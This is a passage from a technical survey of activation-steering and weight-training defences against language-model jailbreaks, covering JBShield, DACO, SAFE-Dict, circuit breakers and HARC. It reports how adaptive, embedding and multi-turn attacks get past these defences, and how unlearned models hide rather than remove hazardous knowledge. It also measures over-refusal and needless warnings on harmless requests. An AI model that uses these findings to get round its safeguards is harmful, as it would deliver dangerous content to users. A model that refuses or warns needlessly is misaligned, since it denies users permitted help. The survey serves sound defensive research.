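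*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-tested the defence on Llama 3 8B and found that attackers who adapted to it succeeded in up to 31% of attempts, even with both adjustments in place. The low success rates in the original paper thus reflected the particular attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. Derya and Sunar also point out that JBShield assumes the defender knows which kind of jailbreak is coming, since it picks a layer and a vector for each kind.

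They propose a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. Representation Trajectory Verification takes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives a profile f of 15 numbers for each prompt. The detector then measures how unusual the profile is:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average profile of a set of example prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together. With a single number, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 would score 3 if the average were 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1. The detector computes a prompt's distance from the harmless examples and from the plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both distances are large, meaning that it resembles neither set. It leaves plainly harmful prompts to the model.

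The new detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attacks that had defeated JBShield. Attacks made with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded in 7% of attempts. Derya and Sunar designed these attacks as well as the defence, so a different attacker may do better.

At the threshold Derya and Sunar chose, the detector wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. When they lowered this rate to 1%, detection of the adapted attacks fell from 100% to 81%. The detector also caught only 58% of the jailbreaks that a language model had rewritten in natural prose, compared with 77% for JBShield, because the profiles of such prompts are close to those of ordinary ones. All these results come from one model.

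### Rotating instead of adding

Addition changes an activation's length as well as its direction. In a plane whose first axis is the concept to strengthen, an activation at (3, 4) has length 5. Adding 1 along the first axis gives (4, 4), with length 5.66. Rotating the activation towards the axis can give (4, 3), which has the same projection of 4 but keeps the length at 5. However, rotation reduces the other component from 4 to 3, whereas addition leaves it unchanged.

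This difference matters little to the next layer, because each layer of a typical transformer rescales its input to a standard size and so responds mainly to direction. Adding 2.33 instead of 1 gives (5.33, 4), which points exactly the same way as (4, 3), so the next layer would treat the two almost identically. But the extra length remains in the residual stream. The vector is now 6.67 long instead of 5, and later layers add contributions of roughly their usual size, so each turns the activation about a quarter less than it otherwise would. Rotation keeps the length at 5, so later layers don't gradually lose influence.

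Rotation is also limited, since it can at most align an activation with the concept, at (5, 0), whereas addition can make the activation arbitrarily long. Full alignment is still damaging because it erases the other component.

*Angular Steering* (2025) made rotation a general method. It picks a plane containing the steering direction d and a second direction e at right angles to it, and turns the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle θ:

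h' = h − P + ‖P‖ (cos θ · d + sin θ · e)

P is the part of h that lies in the plane. The rest of h is unchanged, which should limit interference with unrelated features. The defender sets θ instead of α. *Selective Steering* (2026) extends this method with a way to choose the layers at which to rotate.

The formula's drawback for conditional refusal is that θ is a fixed target, so every activation ends up pointing the same way within the plane. The same setting of θ could move both a harmful request at (3, 4) and a harmless one at (−4, 3) to (4, 3). *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes this collapse and considers it acceptable for a yes-or-no behaviour like refusal. For sycophancy, which comes in degrees, rotation gained only 2.2 percentage points on average. But refusal still has to depend on the request, so fixed-angle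 rotation needs a gate as much as addition does.

Two dimensions are not essential either. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) learns a subspace of n dimensions together with a rotation inside it, and shows that earlier rotation methods are the case n = 2. If the columns of B are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and Q is the rotation, the operation amounts to

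h' = h + B(Q − I)Bᵀh

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Bᵀh reads off the activation's position in the subspace, Q − I gives the change due to the rotation, and B carries that change back into the full activation. The length stays exactly the same. Since training finds both B and Q, the method needs no refusal direction, but for the same reason there is no named concept that a defender could inspect.

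### Concept Enhancement Engineering for robots

Concept Enhancement Engineering (CEE), a 2025 method, combines rotation with concept strengthening and aims to protect language models that plan robots' actions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists it among the defences against jailbreaks that target a robot's task planner, alongside safety prompts and separate checks on each planned action.

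CEE first collects safety-related activation patterns from prompts in several languages. Using several languages is a sensible precaution, since activation capping calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages, and a pattern that recurs across languages is less likely to reflect the wording of one of them. CEE then builds a concept subspace from these patterns, which is a small set of directions instead of a single vector, and uses it to choose a steering direction. During inference, CEE rotates the activation towards that direction.

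The rotation uses spherical linear interpolation, a formula that animators also use to turn objects smoothly. It moves an activation a fraction t of the way along the arc to its target:

h' = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)Ω) · ĥ + sin(tΩ) · c] / sin Ω

Here ĥ is the activation scaled to length one, c is the target direction and Ω is the angle between them. If h = (3, 4), c = (1, 0) and t = ½, the angle shrinks from 53° to 27° and the activation moves to (4.47, 2.24), still with length 5. This keeps some of the difference between requests, unlike rotating every activation to a fixed angle. With t = ½, activations that start 10° and 80° from the target end up 5° and 40° from it.

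Requests that already resemble the safety concept move least under the rotation, which avoids overshooting, but ordinary instructions far from the concept move most, which is the opposite of what a defender wants. Whether the model still follows a harmless instruction after the rotation depends on how the method chooses the target for that instruction. A needless refusal by a chatbot wastes the user's time, but a robot that stops while carrying something hot, or in the middle of a road, creates a new danger. A model can also decline in words while still issuing the command that moves the robot's arm, so counting refusals in the text would overstate the protection.

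## Steering with dictionaries of concepts and single neurons

A single refusal direction treats every hazard alike, and even JBShield divides a request only into harm and jailbreak. Dictionary methods work with hundreds or thousands of concepts at once. They write an activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N = Σ cᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a vector for one concept, such as "gasoline" or "kitchen", and the coefficient cᵢ is the amount of that concept in the activation. Most coefficients should be zero, because any one piece of text involves few concepts. To adjust one hazard, the defender changes its coefficient from cᵢ to cᵢ' and leaves the rest alone:

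h' = h + (cᵢ' − cᵢ) · dᵢ

This adds only the change, so any part of h that the sum fails to capture stays as it was.

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains "kitchen" at (1, 0), "weather" at (0, 1) and "poison" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 4) equals 2 × kitchen + 5 × poison. Setting the poison coefficient to zero leaves only the kitchen part, (2, 0). Removing the projection onto "poison" would work less well, because the kitchen vector points partly along "poison" and raises the projection from 5 to 6.2. Subtracting that projection leaves (1.28, −0.96), which has too little "kitchen" and some negative "weather".

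The same activation also equals 5 × kitchen + 4 × weather, with no poison. A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions always allows several such sums. Dictionary methods usually select the one with the smallest total of coefficients, here 7 instead of 9. It is an assumption that the model itself divides the activation that way.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns the vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary by copying activations. Its encoder turns an activation into coefficients, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an activation:

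c = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

Here σ is typically a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the concept vectors. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|cᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

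In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of learned vectors, called features, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so the features have no labels, and someone has to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

### Amplifying a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified an SAE feature for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model then resisted more jailbreaks, including attempts spread over several turns, but it did worse on a range of standard benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features behind refusal are more entangled with general ability than people had assumed.

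*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) provides independent evidence of such entanglement. It identified about 5% of a model's neurons as "safety neurons", and patching in their activations alone restored over 90% of the safety performance. These neurons overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns. Amplifying a shared neuron to improve safety would therefore disrupt its role in helpfulness.

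Part of the cost may also come from amplifying the feature on every request, the fault of plain addition.

Later results were mixed. AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. Still, single refusal features seem to matter in larger models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work in which one such feature explains much of why Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds answers to multiple-choice questions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is about predicting the side effects of steering before applying it. For defenders, the most useful change has been to label the concepts in the dictionary and adjust many of them by amounts that depend on the request.

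### DACO: a labelled dictionary for models that take images

DACO (Luo, Yang et al., CVPR 2026) starts from a dictionary of 15,661 named concepts taken from WordNet, a database of English words. For each concept, the researchers searched a collection of captioned web images for the 50 image-caption pairs that matched it best, and took 50 poorly matching pairs for contrast. The concept vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups.

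A good match has to fit in both the caption and the picture, so they in effect ranked pairs by the product of the two similarity scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the pair with uneven scores ranks lower.

Some of the labels would surprise a defender. For example, the captions retrieved for "refusal" include "I officially give up" and "I am currently not speaking to you". A vector built from such captions may have little to do with declining a hazardous request.

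A larger model then rates each concept as desirable or undesirable. Luo and colleagues use the concept vectors as the starting values for an SAE's decoder and train it on activations from the same image collection. After training, they label a feature as undesirable if it lies close to the average of the top-ranked undesirable concepts, and label desirable features in the same way. While the model answers, the encoder computes the coefficients and DACO changes them by three rules:

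- An undesirable feature goes to zero.
- A desirable feature gains a fixed amount, 0.7.
- Every other feature stays as it is.

The first rule removes nothing from an activation with no undesirable features, so the size of the correction depends on the request. The second rule applies to every request. DACO makes these changes at five layers, and only for the first 50 tokens of the answer.

Luo and colleagues tested three models on JailBreakV, a set of jailbreaks that combine text and images. A separate classifier scored each answer as safe (1), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (0), and the table gives the average as a percentage. MMMU tests models with college-level questions about images. "Plain addition" adds the ten most desirable concept vectors and subtracts the ten most undesirable ones at a fixed strength.

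| Model and method | Safety score | MMMU questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unsteered | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| with plain addition | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| with DACO | 84.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, unsteered | 20.3% | 34.6% |
| with plain addition | 55.9% | 29.2% |
| with DACO | 80.3% | 33.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B, unsteered | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| with plain addition | 84.7% | 53.2% |
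| with DACO | 97.0% | 62.0% |

DACO was safer than plain addition in all three models and lowered MMMU scores by 1.5 to 4.3 points, compared with 5 to 13 for plain addition. Each token took about 15% longer to generate.

The results depended a good deal on how the SAE was built. An ordinary SAE initialized with random values gave Qwen a safety score of 73.6% and lowered its MMMU score to 48.1%. Initializing the SAE from the concept dictionary instead raised these scores to 80.8% and 51.0%. A randomly initialized TopK autoencoder did about as well, at 82.2% and 50.5%, and a TopK autoencoder initialized from the concept dictionary gave the results in the table. The loss of ability that O'Brien and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the dictionary's quality, though even the best version did not remove it.

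On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with alarming-looking images, DACO raised Qwen's over-refusal rate from 9% to 11%, while plain addition raised it to 18% and a safety prompt to 22%. The rate doesn't capture unnecessary warnings, because a response that warns the user and then does the task counts as an answer. For example, when asked to write a brochure for a family beach, with cigarettes in the picture, the model steered by DACO warned about smoking before writing the brochure.

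Also, DACO probably adjusts harm in general more than it adjusts separate hazards, even though its dictionary has 15,000 concepts. The best threshold for labelling a feature was a cosine distance of 0.11. If this is the usual measure, one minus the cosine, every feature labelled undesirable lies within about 27° of a single average vector for harm, so these features have a lot in common.

### SAFE-Dict: weakening a hazard in a robot's plan

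Vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Their hazards are often physical objects, which suits a dictionary with one vector per object. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to list the objects in the robot's training scenes and a second to write sentences about each object in the style of robot instructions. Each object's concept vector was the main direction of variation in the activations its sentences produced. The second model also gave each concept a harm weight w between 0 and 1.

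For each new instruction, a solver finds a small set of coefficients whose weighted sum comes close to the activation. The trigger adds up the harmful ones:

s = Σ wᵢ|cᵢ|

If s exceeds a threshold of 0.85, SAFE-Dict picks the eight harmful concepts with the largest wᵢ|cᵢ| and weakens each:

cᵢ' = (1 − γ) · cᵢ

With γ = 0.6, a weakened concept keeps 40% of its coefficient. Suppose that, for one instruction, gasoline has a coefficient of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, and stove has a coefficient of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5. Then s = 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, which triggers the rule and reduces the coefficients to 0.28 and 0.24. The concept bowl, with a weight of zero, keeps its full coefficient. Gasoline without stove would give s = 0.63, which would not trigger the rule.

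Wen and colleagues added hazards to standard robot tasks, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. Steering reduced the attack success rate in OpenVLA, an open robot model, from 84.7% to 7.8%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. A safety prompt did worse on both measures, with 41.2% attack success and 67.4% success on ordinary tasks. Results were similar for π0.5, another robot model.

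SAFE-Dict's advantage over other defences varied between sets of jailbreaks. On BadRobot, a set designed for robot systems, SAFE-Dict cut the attack success rate in Llama 3.2 Vision from 73.8% to 6.3%, while the rival defence left it at 63.6%. On another set, RoboPAIR, SAFE-Dict cut the rate from 50.3% to 19.5%, compared with 20.3% for the rival.

In multi-step household tasks, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while its safe-success score rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. The safe-success score can exceed the success rate, so it is evidently not a share of all tasks. The safety prompt raised the safe-success score to 67.9% but cut the success rate to 29.8%.

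The rule has a structural weakness because it weighs objects and ignores what the robot does with them. "Move the gasoline away from the stove" involves the same two concepts as the dangerous instruction and could score about the same. One of the sentences used to build the gasoline vector tells the robot to move a gasoline can away from a heater for safety, so the vector represents gasoline rather than the danger of fire. Some hazards arise only from a combination, such as a metal mug in a microwave, where neither object deserves a high weight on its own.

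To test how selective the edits are, Wen and colleagues suppressed one concept at a time and compared hazardous tasks that involved it with matched harmless ones. The change mainly affected the hazardous tasks linked to that concept. This is better evidence of narrow control than the overall attack success rate, which would also fall if the edit just made the robot worse at tasks in general.

### One vector for each kind of harm

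SafeSteer is coarser, with one vector for each category of harm, and it aims for a safe answer instead of a refusal. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a character in a crime-themed game, who has to talk about crime and can't keep refusing. When asked for insults for a pale person, the steered model suggested telling them to get some sunlight.

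Ghosh and colleagues computed the vector by subtracting a layer's mean attention output on unsafe examples from its mean on safe examples, then added it to the attention output of the same layer. For the safe examples, they tried both harmless questions written to match each category and unrelated everyday instructions from Alpaca.

The unrelated questions gave a more effective vector than the matched ones, even though matching should give a purer vector, because subtraction cancels the topic and leaves the harm. In Llama 2 7B, the matched vector reduced unsafe answers about physical harm from 80% to 55%, and the unrelated one reduced them to zero. In Llama 3 8B, both vectors eliminated unsafe answers in all three categories tested. But for adult content, the matched vector lowered coherence from 2.5 to 1.4 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4, so some of the "safe" answers may have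 made little sense. The unrelated vector raised coherence from 2.7 to 3.5.

One explanation is that a vector built against unrelated text also points away from the topic, and a model that changes the subject gives fewer unsafe answers. That would make SafeSteer safer but less precise than its categories imply. Ghosh and colleagues tested each vector on its own category, which doesn't show whether this explanation is correct.

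In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has had extensive safety training, SafeSteer left between 2% and 7.3% of answers unsafe, depending on the category, compared with between 2% and 31.3% for contrastive activation addition. Helpfulness ratings stayed close to those of the unsteered model, though they fell from 3.3 to 3.0 for questions about terrorism and organised crime. Failures often involved fictional stories, which is a problem for a method meant for games. Ghosh and colleagues say that SafeSteer is not reliable enough to be a system's only safeguard.

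### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

All these dictionaries take work to build, but a model already contains one. The MLP part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its own activation. Apart from any constant term, the MLP's contribution is therefore

m = Σ aᵢwᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and wᵢ its output vector. This has the same form as the dictionary sum, except that it is exact.

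Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated inputs, but three recent lines of work give reason to reconsider. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

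*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap, tests whether neurons are useful for safety. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words their output vectors promote. This required no training or labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

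That difference matters for conditional steering, which needs both a vector and a gate that controls when the vector is added. Inside the model, a neuron's activation is the gate, since the neuron adds its vector only in certain contexts. A defender who adds the vector to every request loses that gate. Neurons could provide a new gate without any training, but it would be the weaker of the two parts.

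### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

Unlearning tries to make a model forget hazardous knowledge so that it doesn't need to refuse. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the unlearned models scored near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, without the letters A to D. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

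新智元 describes two ways that training hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the computation. In others, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and is suppressed shortly before the output. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test hid the answers in the first way. In some models, a very small share of the neurons accounted for part of the effect.

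Like steering, hiding knowledge protects against people who can only write prompts, but much less against anyone who holds the weights. A low score on hazardous questions is also poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed, since it may only be hidden. The finding covers only multiple-choice questions in one subject, and recognising a correct answer is easier than producing a working plan. But it fits a 2024 result from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who found that supposedly forgotten facts came back after further training.

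### How narrow control can be

A dictionary can weaken only the hazardous concepts it contains. When Wen and colleagues built a dictionary from one set of robot tasks and used it on another, the attack success rate fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, so some concepts evidently carried over. A dictionary built for the tasks being tested cut the rate further, to 10.9%.

Making the dictionary bigger helps only up to a point. Beyond 128 concepts, SAFE-Dict's safety improved little and its performance on ordinary tasks began to decline. DACO behaved similarly when Luo and colleagues loosened the rule for labelling a feature as undesirable. Safety improved at first as the rule included more relevant features, then both safety and ability declined as it included irrelevant ones.

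A model can also substitute a related concept for one that has been removed. 新智元 reports that when Shone and Dunlap switched off the neurons behind a model's knowledge that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. A model that has lost access to one hazard might likewise offer the most similar one, which may be just as dangerous. Of 18 facts they tested, 15 took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, so a single neuron can promote a concept but seldom controls everything the model knows about it.

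An intervention aimed at one behaviour can also affect others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that vectors made for behaviours other than refusal raised the attack success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, because they overlapped with the directions involved in refusal. A defender who uses steering to reduce one hazard therefore has to check the others as well.

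SAFE-Dict offers a reasonable compromise by checking more concepts than it edits. Its score sums the activations of all the harmful concepts in its dictionary, so several weak activations can together trigger an intervention, which changes only the eight strongest concepts. A hazard missing from the dictionary can still go undetected if it activates no related concepts.

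## Training the intervention into the weights

All the methods described so far edit the activations each time the model runs. A developer can instead train the model so that its weights produce the desired activations. Unlike ordinary safety training, which scores only the model's text, these methods also score its activations. After training, the model runs without steering software.

### Circuit breakers

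*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, an approach that later work has followed. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the model can still write the harmful text if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations the model needs to write that text. The defender does not have to anticipate every way a user might disguise a request, because the harmful answers have more in common than the requests do.

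Training uses two sets of text, the first of harmful requests and answers and the second of ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, which already refused many requests, Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to the second set. They also removed the requests from some examples in the first set, leaving only the harmful answers, because text that included the request might trigger only the existing refusal.

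They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Training compares the two copies' activations on the same text and minimises two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_original − h_new‖, on harmless text

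At the start, the two copies are identical, so the cosine and the rerouting loss are both 1. If the original activation is (3, 4), moving the new one to (4, −3) makes the two perpendicular and brings the loss to zero. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss, because the formula counts negative cosines as zero. The retain loss is zero only when the harmless activations have not moved.

The total loss at step t of T is

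k(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + k(t/2T) · retain loss

where k is a constant. At first only rerouting counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The rerouting loss penalises the old direction but does not specify a new one, so the model may produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore counted incoherent text as well as stock refusal phrases when they measured over-refusal. They suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has acted, so that the operator can stop the answer and show a proper message.

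The attack success rate, averaged over undisguised requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. General ability barely changed, but the refusal rate for harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, training on broad categories protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

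They also tested circuit breakers on function calls, in which a model's output makes software carry out an action. They wrote 100 harmful requests, such as a request to send a fraudulent email, and supplied the functions needed to fulfill them. In some runs, they forced Llama 3 8B to begin its response with a function call, an option that some providers offer developers.

| | Original model | With a safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
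|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests carried out | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Harmful requests carried out when a call was forced | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Score on ordinary function calls | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

The safety prompt hardly helped once the model had to begin with a function call, presumably because it could no longer open with a refusal. Circuit breakers do not rely on an opening refusal. However, Zou and colleagues had added harmful function calls to the training data, so these results do not show that protection learned from chat carries over to actions.

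Later tests found large gaps. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by optimising the numerical vectors that enter the model in place of words. Zou and colleagues had reported a rate of 9.6% for such attacks on Llama. These attacks require access to the model's internals. Multi-turn attacks matter more for a deployed chatbot. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded when they approached a harmful goal gradually over several turns, whereas Zou and colleagues had focused on single-turn conversations.

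### HARC: training harm and refusal to rise together

Circuit breakers push harmful activations away without asking which signals they contain. *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, starts from the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Its researchers measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of jailbreak:

- Role-play prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high.
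- Paraphrased requests lowered the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Requests disguised as code left both signals low.

The second result is hard to explain if the refusal signal alone determines the model's answer, because these jailbreaks succeeded while that signal was active.

The researchers then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both signals were strong again under role-play and paraphrase, and moderate under code disguise. The model therefore often represents its own text as harmful once it has begun to comply, even if it did not represent the request as harmful.

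HARC trains both signals to rise on harmful requests, first in the prompt and again in the answer. In the prompt, it uses the harm direction at the end of the user's message and the refusal direction at the end of the template. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations at those two places and their directions, the losses are

harmful request: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

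harmless request: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The margin m is 0.5. A role-play jailbreak with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = −0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. Its loss reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. A harmless request has no loss if neither cosine is positive.

The same formulas apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with two new directions. The harm direction there is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. The full objective is

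L = L_prompt + L_answer + 10 · L_KL + L_text

L_KL penalises changes to the model's next-token predictions on harmless conversations. L_text is ordinary refusal training, which makes a written refusal more likely after a harmful request. Training changes the activations, so the software recomputes the directions every 200 steps and moves the old ones 30% of the way towards the new ones.

The name "coupling" overstates the connection, because the harm and refusal terms are separate and neither makes refusal depend on harm. Any link can only come from training that raises both signals on the same examples. Some link did emerge, since the harm and refusal directions became more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them.

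The researchers compared HARC with other methods on four kinds of jailbreak. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harm score rescales the average rating so that 0 is least harmful and 1 is most harmful. *HARC* calls this an attack success rate, but a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every answer was rated 2. General ability is the average score on five tests, including mathematics, coding and instruction following.

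| Model and method | Harm score | Harmless XSTest questions refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| with CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 55.9% |
| with circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 66.6% |
| with DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| with HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| with CAST | 0.589 | 12.6% | 69.8% |
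| with circuit breakers | 0.509 | 5.7% | 70.1% |
| with DPO | 0.324 | 16.5% | 70.3% |
| with HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC has the best balance in both models. RepBend, another method that trains on activations, had an even lower harm score on Qwen, but only because the model refused every harmless XSTest question. The comparison with CAST, which adds its vector at run time, is less informative because the researchers used the layers and strength from a demonstration without tuning them to each model. They also describe computing a refusal vector but not the condition vector that should keep CAST from refusing harmless requests.

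Much of HARC's gain comes from its conventional parts, the refusal text and the KL penalty. On three of the jailbreaks, Llama's harm score was 0.492 without protection, 0.233 with only these parts, and 0.120 with the full method. They thus account for about 70% of the improvement in Llama and, by the same calculation, about half in Qwen.

Code-disguised requests remained the hardest, with harm scores of 0.29 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. The researchers say this is because the activations for these requests lie almost at right angles to both directions, so the loss has almost no gradient. But a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, so the gradient should be largest there. A more likely reason is that the training data lacked requests in this form, and the researchers themselves suggest including such examples when computing the directions.

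HARC lowered the harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.523 to 0.148 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the reduction in over-refusal did not carry over to these models. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.8% to 6.5% in Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% in Qwen, and on a second set of harmless requests Qwen's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The researchers did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it works.

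### Why a linear edit may not remove harm

Both methods assume that training can move harmful activations without disturbing harmless ones. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, which presents the COCA method, treats a good intervention as one that erases the harmful concept, so that the model can no longer use it to produce harmful answers. JBShield, by contrast, strengthens the harm concept to help the model recognise harmful requests. The COCA paper argues that erasure can leave harmless behaviour intact when concepts are linear, but not in the general non-linear case.

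Running a pump against a closed valve is dangerous, and so is opening the valve while the pump is off. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 if the pump is on and −1 if it is off, and the second is 1 if the valve is open and −1 if it is closed. The safe states are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dangerous ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Both pairs average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no steering vector. No straight line separates the pairs either. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for linear erasure, which makes the group averages equal so that no linear classifier can tell the groups apart. Here the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two numbers is −1 only in the dangerous states, so multiplying them still reveals the danger. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that nonlinear predictors can likewise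 recover a concept from real activations after linear erasure.

An edit could hide the danger completely by deleting the second number, but that would remove the information about whether the valve was open, which the model also needs for harmless questions.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) puts a number on this loss. If X is the original activation, A is the concept and Z is what remains after perfect erasure, then

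I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If the four pump states are equally likely, X carries 2 bits. Knowing whether the state is dangerous narrows four possibilities to two, so perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit, which is exactly what deleting the valve number keeps.

COCA's claim is too broad if it means that non-linearity always causes damage. Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers. A request is harmful whenever the first number is far from zero in either direction, and the second number has nothing to do with harm. This boundary is not linear, but deleting the first number removes the information about harm and leaves the second number intact. Damage occurs when harmless tasks need the same information. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) likewise attributes the difficulty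 to correlations between the target concept and others.

A non-linear edit can also do better than a linear one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to split an activation into the concept and a remainder that is statistically independent of it. If the two parts reconstruct the activation perfectly, changing only the concept part steers exactly. In the pump example, the remainder could be the state of the pump. Changing "dangerous" to "safe" while the pump is on would move (1, −1) to (1, 1), which opens the valve. No fixed vector could correct both dangerous states, because the valve must open in one and close in the other.

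### Naming the concept before deciding

COCA changes the model instead of the edit. It rewrites the training data so that each response includes explicit reasoning, in which the model identifies the concept behind the request, judges whether it is harmful, and then decides how to respond.

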